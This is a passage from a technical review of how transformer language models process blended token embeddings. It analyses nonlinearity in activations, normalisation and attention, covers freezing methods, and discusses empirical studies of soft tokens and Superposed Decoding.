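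The error occurs only because the neuron is on for one input and off for the other. With inputs of +2 and +4, the neuron would pass both through unchanged, and its output for the blend would equal the average of its separate outputs. A ReLU neuron's output for a blend is never above that average, so features that depend on such neurons tend to be weaker in a blend.

Most recent models use smooth functions instead. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. For inputs of +2 and −2, its outputs are 1.76 and −0.24, which average 0.76. GELU is similar and gives an average of 0.95. Both still return 0 for the even blend. These functions have no sharp corner at zero, but they still curve between the two components' inputs.

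Gated blocks, such as the SwiGLU blocks in Llama models, also multiply values together, which is another nonlinear step. They compute two numbers for each neuron, apply SiLU to one, and multiply the result by the other. The multiplication would break the property even without the SiLU. If the two numbers are 1 and 3 for A, and 3 and 1 for B, both products are 3, but the blend gives 2 × 2 = 4. A gated neuron can therefore respond more strongly or more weakly to a blend than the average of its separate responses.

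A large model has thousands of neurons per layer, and many of them switch at different mixing weights. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that changed sign between one prompt and another, yet the model's output typically showed a single sharp jump. Most of these switches must have small effects or cancel out, so a neuron that switches near the jump didn't necessarily cause it.

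### The last normalisation and the softmax

The last normalisation affects how confident the output is. If the two final states are orthogonal and equally long, it enlarges their blend by the same factor as before, 1.31 at w = 0.7. Ignoring any learned shift, this makes all the logits 1.31 times the average of the endpoint logits. Without this enlargement, the final softmax would turn the averaged logits into a geometric mixture, making token 1 in the three-token example about 6 times as likely as token 2. With the enlarged logits, token 1 is about 11 times as likely.

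Results from Baroni and colleagues indicate how much this step matters on ordinary text. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the last normalisation's divisor held fixed, then measured the effect by removing the head's output and letting the divisor change. In GPT-2 Small, the two figures differed by 49 per cent of the average effect. Removing a head's output is different from blending inputs, but the results show that a fixed divisor can be a poor approximation even when only one head's contribution changes.

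### How nonlinear trained blocks are

To measure how far real blocks are from linear, several researchers have fitted the best affine function to a block's inputs and outputs on ordinary text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for the feed-forward blocks of three small 12-layer models. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in the output that the affine function explains.

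In GPT-2, an affine function fitted to the third block had an R² of 0.996, but one fitted to the ninth had only 0.22. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its R² values follow a very different pattern. For example, the second block scored 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia. A small Llama model with gated blocks ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. A model's architecture is therefore not enough to tell which of its blocks will distort a blend. When Whipp added a limited set of pairwise products to the affine function, R² rose by less than 0.01 in most blocks, so a simple product correction won't repair them.

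Anyone who trains the linear fit by gradient descent and stops early could mistake slow training for nonlinearity. On GPT-2's second block, Whipp's linear layer reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact least-squares solution reaches 0.95.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, instead measured the damage to the whole model by replacing one feed-forward block at a time with its best linear fit and recording the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

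| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +29% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out the first layer, where the replacement was catastrophic, and Balogh tested only some layers of the three smaller Pythia models. In most models, the damage from the replacement is concentrated in one or two layers, which would be the natural place to look first for the cause of a failed test.

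Balogh also looked for tokens that consistently need the nonlinear function. Of the 221 found in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 occurred often enough in another set to check, and only 47 of those still qualified. Whether a token needs nonlinear processing depends on its context, so a researcher can't pick tokens in advance that will be safe to blend.

R² is a poor guide to how much replacing a block will harm a model. Whipp found nearly the same R² for the second blocks of Pythia and Llama, 0.45 and 0.47, but replacing them raised perplexity by 63 points in one model and 19 in the other. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that eight directions contained about 95 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream, but keeping only those directions in the middle layers raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. A linear map could therefore explain 95 per cent of the variance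 in a block's output and still miss most of the information that later layers use.

In Salfati's linear fits to whole blocks, including attention, R² was about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, it rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. The Mistral results suggest that early blocks distort blends most, but only a test with blends can confirm this. All these fits use ordinary text, and a block that is nearly linear on ordinary text may not be nearly linear on a blend, whose vectors lie between those of real tokens.

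### Tracking and freezing

A search can start by calculating the recovered weight and the blended state's distance from the line between the endpoints after every attention and feed-forward block. This works from the first layer at the blended slot. At the last position of the prompt, the two endpoint states are identical until attention brings in information from the slot, so before then the formula for the weight divides by zero.

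Backour calculated the CALIB score, which is 1 when the recovered weights are exact, at several depths. For Qwen3.5-4B it fell to 0.82 after the first layer, 0.51 a quarter of the way through, and 0.33 at the end. About three-quarters of the loss occurred in the first quarter of the network. For Gemma-4-E4B the score fell to 0.39 a quarter of the way through but rose to 0.54 by halfway. Later layers can thus undo part of a distortion, so a sharp drop at one layer may not cause the error in the output.

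To test a cause, one can freeze the suspected part, which means fixing the quantity that makes it nonlinear. This is an established technique in interpretability. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze attention patterns and normalisation divisors so that, for one prompt, the direct interactions between features become linear. With a fixed pattern, an attention block just takes a weighted sum with constant weights, which is an affine operation. For blends, the procedure would be:

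1. Run A and B separately and record every normalisation scale (one over the divisor), attention pattern and gate value at every position. A neuron's gate value is its output divided by its input, so it is 1 or 0 for ReLU and the sigmoid factor for SiLU. In a gated block, it is the number that multiplies the other branch.
2. Run the blend normally and measure the distance between its output and the geometric mixture (the result of linear layers followed by a softmax).
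3. Run the blend again with one kind of part frozen in all layers. Each frozen quantity takes the weighted average of its two recorded values, with the same weights as the blend.
4. Calculate what share of the distance has disappeared.
5. For the parts that made a difference, repeat the test one layer at a time.

The values have to be recorded separately for each position. Baroni and colleagues note that in GPT-2 the vector at the first position is often nearly ten times as long as the others, so a single average scale would fit neither the first position nor the rest. At w = 1 and w = 0, the frozen values equal the endpoint's own, so the output must match that endpoint's ordinary run.

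The original endpoint runs should remain the reference. If all the scales, patterns and gates are fixed, any transformer is affine up to the softmax, so it will always pass a test against its own frozen endpoints.

A fully linear network is a good check on the code, because its output for any blend, even of whole texts, must equal the geometric mixture up to rounding error. *Linear Language Models* describes such a network, which has no activation functions or normalisation and combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention. It learned to write grammatical text in the style of simple children's stories. This much linearity makes predictions much worse. A similar model with a single nonlinear step reached a loss of 3.02 on these stories, compared with 2.12 for a one-layer transformer of the same width.

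### What freezing can miss

Freezing a quantity at its average doesn't always make a part respond linearly. Each of these parts multiplies a linear quantity x by a factor g, which is the normalisation scale, the attention weight or the gate value. Let ḡ and x̄ be the weighted averages over the two endpoints. The average of the separate outputs is then

w g_A x_A + (1−w) g_B x_B = ḡ x̄ + w(1−w)(g_A − g_B)(x_A − x_B)

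but the frozen part returns only ḡ x̄. For the ReLU neuron with inputs of +2 and −2, g is 1 for A and 0 for B. The frozen output at w = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0 = 0, exactly as before, and the missing term is 0.25 × 1 × 4 = 1. Freezing recovers nothing here, even though the neuron is plainly at fault.

The copying head has the same problem. At w = 0.5, its average pattern splits attention between positions 3 and 7, as the blend already did. At w = 0.7, freezing raises the share of "Mary" from less than 1 per cent to 9 per cent, still far below 30 per cent. Freezing fully fixes the problem only if g is the same at both endpoints, as it is for a normalisation step whose two input vectors have the same length.

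A better test for an attention or feed-forward block is to replace its whole output with the weighted average of its outputs in the two separate runs. This average includes the missing term, so the test shows how much the final output would improve if that one block were linear. The test is informative only for one or a few blocks at a time, because replacing every block's output makes the final state correct by construction.

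The effects of freezing different parts can also interact. In an invented example, a blend's output is 0.60 nats from the geometric mixture. Freezing the normalisation alone reduces this to 0.50, freezing attention alone reduces it to 0.45, and freezing both reduces it to 0.10. The joint reduction is 0.50, twice the sum of the separate reductions. It can also be smaller than the sum, when freezing either part removes the same error. Each part is therefore worth testing twice, once by freezing only that part and once by freezing everything else.

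Such interactions are common in practice. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the attention heads to change a name that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. They attribute this to heads in later layers, which start attending to a position when an earlier head stops.

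Salfati found that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.7. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, far more than the sum of the increases from replacing each block alone. This happened because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block, which made that block's linear fit less accurate.

Freezing a component can improve results in one model and worsen them in another. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports setting a few selected entries to zero before certain attention layers, with and without freezing the normalisation divisor. In a 340-million-parameter model, freezing raised the average score on four benchmarks from 4.5 to 15.2 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for the intact model. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing lowered the score from 28.9 to 22.3 per cent.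 If freezing a component makes a blend's output worse, that component may have been offsetting an error elsewhere.

### An exact linear map for one input

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes all the nonlinear quantities at once, at the values they take for a single input sequence. SiLU, for example, becomes multiplication by a fixed number. What remains is linear in the input embeddings, so the model's final vector y equals a sum with one matrix J_i for each input token:

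y = Σ J_i x_i

In double precision the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, which is about as exact as that precision allows. Golden shows this for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the paper, includes a compressed Llama model with 70 billion. The method works for models whose linear layers have no bias terms.

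This doesn't mean that the models respond linearly to blends. The function y = x² can also be written as x times x. If we freeze the first factor at 3, we get the linear map y = 3x, which gives the right answer, 9, at x = 3. At x = 5 it gives 15 instead of 25. An exact linear map at one input is no evidence of linearity, because for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns the first into the second. Golden's matrices are useful because they come from the model's own computation, so their structure can show which input tokens influenced the prediction and how.

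A test of linearity involves three inputs, and each has its own matrices. For a single blended token on its own, the property (before the softmax) would require

J_blend (w x_A + (1−w) x_B) = w J_A x_A + (1−w) J_B x_B

This holds if all three matrices are the same, but the method doesn't ensure that they are. Golden recomputes them for every sequence and reports that they change greatly even a short distance from the original input. He therefore calls the maps "pointwise" linear, which describes them better than the earlier title's "locally linear", a term that normally means one map holds throughout a small region. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that their frozen model matches the original exactly on one prompt but diverges from it as the activations move away from their values on that prompt.

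Golden suggests that the behaviour between inputs matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, but this is not true of blends. One could test linearity by applying the matrices computed for A to the embeddings of B and comparing the result with B's real output. A close match in both directions, and for several blends in between, would be evidence of a linear response. The match at A itself is not evidence, because it is exact for any model the method can handle.

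## What pretrained models do when one position is blended

A linear fit or a frozen network can suggest where a model will distort a blend, but finding out what the model does with a blend requires running it on one. Several groups have published such runs on pretrained models, which were trained only on ordinary tokens. Some report that the model follows one component and ignores the rest, while others report smooth curves from one answer to the other, though the same curve can fit both descriptions.

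### Three colours in one slot

Backour blended three words for things of different colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", with half the weight on the first and a quarter on each of the others. The blend filled the slot in "What color is [slot]? Answer with a single word." A linear response would be about 50 per cent red, 25 per cent green and 25 per cent blue. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the prediction was 99.5 per cent red.

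The softmax could account for part of this. Suppose each word alone gives its own colour almost all the probability and each of the other two colours a small probability ε. If everything before the softmax preserved the blend, red would be (1/ε)^0.25 times as likely as green or blue. With ε at one in a million, red would get 94 per cent of the probability. To reach 99.5 per cent, ε would have to be about one in 25 billion. Unless ε is that small, something before the softmax must also favour the red component.

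Backour then varied the weights over the grid of 325 three-way blends, using Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. Almost every blend inside the triangle gave one nearly pure colour, and the colour changed across narrow boundaries. The map shows only the probabilities of "red", "green" and "blue", so it would not show whether a blend made a fourth colour likely.

Six sets of words are a small sample. The 1,000-item benchmark of two-way blends is much larger, but its published CALIB scores measure hidden states instead of answers. CALIB is 1 for exact preservation and 0 for a hard switch at w = 0.5.

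A simple case helps interpret the scores in between. Suppose the recovered weight stays at 0, rises to 1 along a straight ramp centred on w = 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the ramp has slope s, the average error is (1 − 1/s)/4, so CALIB equals the ramp's width, 1/s. A score of 0.13 would then mean the whole change happens between w = 0.435 and w = 0.565. Transitions centred elsewhere score lower, so if the items switch at different weights, their ramps could be wider than the score suggests.

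| Model | Trained | Untrained controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 | 0.409 |

After the last layer, every trained model scored below its untrained controls, and larger models scored lower in both families. The controls' scores also fell with size, so part of the trend comes from the architecture. From Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-27B, the trained and untrained scores both fell by 0.119, so the larger architecture could explain that whole drop. Over the full range of sizes, though, the trained scores fell much further than the controls' scores.

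The profile through depth shows where training makes the difference.

| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Gemma-4-E4B, trained | Gemma-4-E4B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| 12.5% | 0.678 | 0.837 | 0.651 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.507 | 0.873 | 0.385 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.464 | 0.824 | 0.539 | 0.825 |
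| 75% | 0.391 | 0.774 | 0.461 | 0.790 |
| 100% | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.765 |

After one layer, the trained Qwen model preserved the blend better than its untrained controls, and the trained Gemma model did about as well as its controls. An eighth of the way through the network, both trained models did clearly worse than their controls. The untrained networks partly recovered after the first layer and then declined slowly, while the trained Qwen model got worse at every depth measured.

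The score of exactly 1 before the first layer suggests that Backour read the state at the slot itself, since the recovered weight is undefined at the last position until attention has run. But the answer comes from the last position, and attention can copy information there from the slot at any layer, including early ones where the blend is still largely intact. The final score of 0.13 at the slot is therefore weaker evidence about the answer than it seems. The colour test does measure the answer, and its result supports the same conclusion.

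### Blends from a model's own reasoning

One advantage of soft tokens is that they arise while a model is working on a problem. Wu and colleagues collected QwQ-32B's predictions at nearly a million reasoning steps on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They compared predictions over the whole vocabulary from three runs, one with the soft token and one with each of its two leading components. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the soft-token run was mostly near zero for the leading component and often near the maximum for the second.

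A linear model would produce much the same pattern when the leading component has nearly all the weight, as the calculation for a 96 to 4 blend showed. The paper also mentions exceptions to the pattern, at steps where the soft token's output differed from the leading component's.

Wu and colleagues set some blends by hand at 0.6/0.4, which avoids the problem of lopsided weights. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten highest-scoring tokens in the blended run and the five highest in each single-token run, then counted how many of each five appeared among the ten.

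In the first two or three layers, both counts rose. After that, the leading component's count climbed until all five of its tokens were on the list, while the second component's count fell but didn't reach zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the remainder to tokens that both components predict. They conclude that the network starts on both paths and prunes one over successive layers.

The counts are hard to convert into weights. Suppose the second component gives one token a probability of 99 per cent, while the leading component spreads its probability over a dozen tokens. In a perfectly linear model with 0.6/0.4 weights, that one token would have a probability of about 0.4, but the other four of the second component's top five could easily miss the top ten, leaving it with a count of one out of five. The experiment also has no runs at 0.4/0.6, so it can't separate the effect of the larger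 weight from that of the context, which already favoured the same token.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues instead replaced soft tokens with ordinary ones. As QwQ-32B worked on 500 competition problems, they ran the model twice every 50 steps, once with the current soft token and once with only its leading component, keeping all earlier tokens the same. Their average cosine similarity of 0.996 comes from this comparison. The KL divergence between the logit-lens distributions fell to about 0.0001 nats in the middle layers and reached at most about 0.1, with the largest values in the first and last layers.

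But these soft tokens were nearly pure, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 96 to 4 blend of two tokens. If two embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, a 96 to 4 blend has a cosine of 0.999 with its main component before any layer has processed it. The measured 0.996 is slightly lower than that, so the model didn't need to discard anything to reach it.

The KL divergence is no more decisive. Suppose the two components have different top tokens and each gives the other's top token a probability of 0.0001. For a 96 to 4 blend, an exactly linear output would be only 0.20 nats from the leading component's output. The figure would be lower still for the many real soft tokens that mix more similar alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their soft tokens were already close to ordinary ones, and note that many combined tokens such as "(" and "{", which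 hardly represent different lines of reasoning.

For this reason they repeated the comparison with equal weights on the model's top 3, 10 or 15 tokens, in both QwQ-32B and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. In the middle layers, the blends still gave nearly the same distributions as the most likely token alone. Equal weights can't have favoured that token, so presumably the context that made it most likely did. However, the comparison didn't include a run with a different ordinary token, such as the second most likely. If that run also gave nearly the same distribution in the middle layers, the similarity would only show that those layers' logit-lens readings depend little on the current token.

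Accuracy and solution length suggest that the model did not treat equal blends exactly like their leading token. QwQ-32B solved 97.1 per cent of the 500 competition problems with ordinary decoding and 94.0 per cent with equal blends of three tokens, and its average solution grew from 4,326 to 5,388 tokens. Neither figure should have changed much if the model had treated every blend as its leading token.

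In a further test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal-weight blends of randomly drawn tokens, so the model's own preferences did not affect the choice of components. They measured the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at each layer. Entropy dropped sharply in the last layers of the trained model, however many tokens were blended, but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. Across checkpoints saved during training, the final entropy fell gradually as the model was trained on more text.

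Low entropy means that the model put most of its probability on a few next tokens, but these may not be the ones that any component predicts. High entropy in the random network does not mean that it preserved the blend, because an untrained network gives a nearly uniform prediction for ordinary tokens too. The entropy of the arithmetic mixture would be a better reference. For ten components that each predict a different token with certainty, the mixture's entropy is 2.3 nats, and an output entropy well below that would show that the trained model had dropped some of the components.

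The balanced tests show that trained networks often end up close to one interpretation even when the input doesn't strongly favor it, which makes it less likely that unequal weights fully explain the results. But only the 0.6/0.4 test tracked both components separately, and it did so by counting tokens on a list.

### Apples, bananas and "green"

Marro and colleagues found more continuous behavior in older models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they asked Llama 3 "Are ★ red?" and moved the blend at ★ from "apples" to "bananas", the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether the blend was a fruit, the answer was "yes" throughout. The second result is weak evidence about linearity, since the answer is the same at both endpoints, but it shows that the model doesn't treat the blend as nonsense.

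They also tested 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions per pair: one about a property both objects have, one about a property neither has, and one about a property unique to each object. They blended the two versions of each question, one for each object, in 40 steps and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They dropped questions whose two versions differed in token count, which left 59 per cent of the 200 on average. Some of the remaining objects may have taken up more than one token, in which case the blend covered more than one position.

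The measure of smoothness is each curve's steepest slope divided by its total range. A straight line scores 1, and a jump within a single step scores about 40.

| Model | Usable questions | Steepest slope | Questions that left the endpoints' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 84% | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 5.4 | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 7.4 | 23% |
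| Llama 2 13B | 34% | 9.0 | 24% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 34% | 9.3 | 15% |

The average slope was 6.2. A curve that kept that slope throughout its transition would move from one answer to the other within 16 per cent of the range of weights. On the ramp described earlier, a width of 0.16 corresponds to a CALIB score of 0.16, about the same as Gemma-4-31B's. So a curve can be smooth, with no sudden jump, and still give a nearly pure answer at most weights. If the transition were centred on an even blend, a blend of 70 per cent apples would lie well outside it.

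The comparison is only approximate, because Marro and colleagues measured answers and Backour scored hidden states. An S-shaped curve is also gentler at its ends than in the middle, so it would score somewhat higher than a straight ramp with the same maximum slope. The softmax adds to the steepness of the answers too. If the endpoints give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the curve's steepest slope is 2.3 on this scale even when everything before the softmax is linear.

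Half of the questions should have the same answer at both endpoints. For these, the total range is small, so dividing by it can turn a small fluctuation into a steep slope. Averaging over only the questions with different answers would be more informative and might give a lower result. The differences between models may also come from which questions were usable rather than from the models themselves, since the models with the fewest usable questions have the steepest slopes.

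The last column of the table is direct evidence against linearity. An average of two numbers lies between them, so under the arithmetic mixture the probability of either answer would stay between its values at the endpoints. In 21 per cent of usable questions, the probability of "yes" or "no" went outside that range by at least 0.05 at some point. Collapse can't explain this either, because an output that copies one component stays within the range.

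A geometric mixture can explain some of these cases because it can raise a token's probability above both endpoints, as it did for token 3 in the three-token example. It can't push a token below both endpoints, because the weighted geometric mean of the endpoint probabilities is at least the smaller of the two, and normalisation can only raise it. Marro and colleagues count departures in both directions together, but separate counts would show how often the layers before the softmax must be responsible.

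The same reasoning applies to their most surprising example. When asked for the most common colour of the blend, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" in the middle of the range, and Gemma 2 partly did. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But apples and unripe bananas can both be green. If "green" is a minor answer for both fruits, while "red" is very unlikely for bananas and "yellow" for apples, averaging the logits would favour "green" in the same way, without any such knowledge.

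One could check this by calculating the geometric mixture of the two endpoint distributions and comparing its probability for "green" with the model's. If the model's probability is much higher, the explanation must lie in the earlier layers. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the blended word, the answer moved between tokens for apples and bananas and no third word appeared, which favours the simpler explanation.

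The effect of blending depends on the type of question. Questions with two opposite answers produce a transition between them, questions with a shared answer produce none, and open questions can produce a third answer. The slope of the transition also varies between pairs of components, and the clearest evidence for this comes from an earlier study.

### Steps between unrelated prompts

In 2024, Janiak and colleagues studied blends one layer further in, at the last position only. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from a collection of English books and tracked the relative distance between the final state and one endpoint. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

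In networks with random weights, the distance grew almost linearly. In trained networks, the state hardly moved at first, changed abruptly near the middle, and then hardly moved again. This change became sharper as training went on, though it stopped sharpening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the larger OLMo. It was also sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues call the ranges where the state hardly moved "stable regions".

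Blending after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves, but a marked jump remained. For three hand-written pairs, the difference between the logits of the two top next tokens changed in much the same way as the distance. The jumps therefore affect predictions, at least in these examples.

Prompts that behave as similar in this experiment may share a last token rather than a meaning. Janiak and colleagues interpret the regions as groups of prompts with similar meanings, and some hand-written pairs fit that view, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". But when they sorted random pairs by slope, the pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 all shared a last token, and those above 10 had different last tokens. Many of the low-slope pairs had little else in common. For example, one prompt ended in "And when the" and its partner in "how much I am in the".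 After one layer, the state at the last position still mostly encodes that token, so two prompts that end in "the" start with similar vectors whatever they mean.

A straight curve between two vectors for the same token is weak evidence of linearity, because the vectors are probably close together and nearly any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Pairs of different tokens that still give a straight curve, like "mist" and "dust", are more informative. In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models may distinguish even very similar prompts.

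In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested whether such steps occur only between states that real text produces. They moved between pairs of states along an arc that keeps the vector's length constant, ran each point through several layers, and measured how fast the result changed. Between two real states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the result changed slowly near both ends of the arc and quickly in between. Between artificial states with similar statistics, the fast stretch was usually missing.

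If one draws a real pair and an artificial pair at random, the real pair has the higher barrier in 94 to more than 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Steps therefore appear between states of the kind the model learned to process, and are not just what these layers do to any two distant vectors. The shortening of blends can't be the cause either, because the arc keeps the length constant. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the feed-forward blocks. They tested only a few layers at a time and measured hidden states, so their results concern the mechanism and not the final output.

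### Is Gemma an exception?

Janiak and colleagues report that GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved like the ones they studied in detail but Gemma did not, though they give no curves for Gemma. If Gemma does respond more linearly, we might learn from its design or training how to preserve blends.

The newer results make that unlikely. All three Gemma 4 models in Backour's study scored far below their untrained controls, and the largest scored nearly as low as the largest Qwen model. Gemma-4-E4B kept more of the blend than Qwen3.5-4B (0.475 against 0.332), and its score didn't fall steadily through the layers. But this is a difference of degree, and it is much smaller in the larger models.

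Older Gemma models don't stand out clearly either. In the tests by Marro and colleagues, the slopes for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 were close to Llama 3's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B, the main model in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the last-position state at an early layer towards a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones left the flat region. They found similar behaviour in five other models, including Llama and Mistral.

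They avoided the last layer because states there behave unusually, whereas Janiak and colleagues measured after it. This difference could explain the Gemma exception, but nobody seems to have tested that. The rotations also differ from blends because a rotation leads away from one real state without necessarily leading to another.

In the same experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared rotations towards one meaningful direction, such as the difference between "he" and "she" sentences, with rotations towards an even combination of two. Rotations towards the combination had to go further to leave the flat region. By their median estimate, the difference is only about 5 per cent when both directions are equally effective, and it is close to zero for random directions. So the layers seem to suppress a combination of features slightly more than a single feature, but the effect is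 far too small to explain the steps.

### What the measurements can be compared on

The studies differ most in what they measured, which limits how far one can combine their results.

| Study | Blends | Output measured | Hidden states measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backour | Two and three words, full range of weights | Three colour words | Recovered weight |
| Wu and colleagues | Soft tokens, and two tokens at 0.6/0.4 | Full vocabulary for soft tokens | Top-ten lists at 0.6/0.4 |
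| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Soft tokens, and equal weights | Full vocabulary | Cosine, entropy and KL divergence by layer |
| Marro and colleagues | Two objects in 40 steps | "Yes" and "no", and all likely tokens for some prompts | None |
| Janiak and colleagues | Last-position states after layer 1 | Two tokens, for three pairs | Distance after the last layer |

Despite these differences, the studies agree that trained models don't respond linearly to blends of clearly different tokens. The output or hidden state usually stays close to that of one component over much of the range and changes quickly in between. In comparisons with random networks, trained networks responded less linearly or favored a few tokens more strongly. Both studies that compared several sizes of the same model found sharper transitions in larger models. Blends of similar components can produce nearly linear responses,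 but the evidence comes from small models and from pairs whose vectors were often already close together.

It is less clear how far the outputs are from the arithmetic mixture. Backour's colour test comes closest to measuring this, because each word has one obvious colour and the expected shares are easy to state. For balanced blends in a slot, none of the studies reports the distance from the arithmetic mixture over the full vocabulary or compares it with the distance from the geometric mixture. Wu and colleagues nearly had the necessary data. For a soft token with two main components, their three runs and the token's weights are enough to calculate both mixtures. Repeating the three runs at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 would show how much of the failure arises before the softmax.

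## What happens when drafts or whole texts are blended

When only one position is blended, most of the model's input is still ordinary text. Methods that generate text from blends add another blended position at every step, and each new blend depends on the model's output for the earlier ones, so errors can build up.

### Three drafts in one run

Superposed Decoding, the 2024 method from Shen and colleagues, writes several drafts of a continuation with one run per token. For three drafts, the procedure is:

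1. Run the model on the prompt and start a draft with each of the three most likely next tokens.
2. Feed in a blend of the drafts' latest tokens, using each draft's share of the total probability as its weight.
3. Combine each draft with each of the three most likely tokens in the output, which gives nine candidates.
4. Score the candidates, keep the best three, and go back to step 2.

The model returns one distribution for all three drafts. If one draft ends in "New" and another in "San", that distribution may favour both "York" and "Diego", but it doesn't indicate which draft each belongs to. Shen and colleagues get this information from n-gram models, which are tables of how often short sequences of tokens occur in a large collection of text. In the main experiments, the probability of a new token in a given draft is proportional to

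p_model^0.46 × p_n-gram^0.54

The n-gram models process each draft separately, so they can reject "New Diego". They have slightly more than half the weight in the combined method, although the text they write on their own is poor. Its perplexity, measured by the larger Llama-2-70B, was 153, compared with 5.2 for ordinary sampling. The three drafts from the combined method scored 5.0, 8.0 and 10.1.

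Shen and colleagues turned off the n-gram models for two sets of factual questions. The top draft was about as accurate as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This result is weak evidence about blending, because answers to such questions are often only a few tokens long and the first token of every draft comes from an unblended run.

The linearity test described earlier used ten batches of ten prompts from a collection of web pages. Shen and colleagues took the tokens to blend from beam search, a standard method that runs the model on each draft separately. The cosine similarity between Llama-2-7B's output for the blend and the weighted sum of its separate outputs averaged at least 0.6 for the first ten of 20 steps. The match worsened after that, so they recommend drafts of ten tokens. For longer texts, they suggest picking one draft every few steps and restarting from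 it.

When measured after each layer, the cosine starts at 1, drops over the first few layers, and gradually recovers in the later ones. Later layers may repair some of the distortion, but the cosine would also rise if states for unrelated texts became more alike towards the end of the network, as they do in GPT-2. The test doesn't include a baseline for unrelated states or compare probabilities, so it can't distinguish these explanations or rule out that the model followed a single draft.

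The drafts also tend to be similar, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they often differ only in wording. In all three drafts for a prompt about the Titanic, the ship's fate "was sealed when it" either "struck" or "hit" an iceberg. Even a convincing match on such drafts would be weak evidence about blends of unrelated tokens.

### How feedback changes the weights

When a method sets the weights of each blend from the model's previous output, a small distortion at one step carries into the input at the next. Backour analyses the simplest case, with two components and two possible next tokens. Suppose the blend contains token A with weight w and token B with weight 1 − w. Token A′ is the natural successor to A, and B′ to B.

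Let Δ_A be the log-odds of A′ over B′ when the model reads A alone, and Δ_B the same log-odds when it reads B alone. Two numbers summarise them:

L = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

b = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2

L measures how much the model's predictions after A and after B differ, and b measures any bias toward A′ shared by both predictions. If A′ has a probability of 98 per cent after A, and B′ has 98 per cent after B, then L is about 4 and b is 0.

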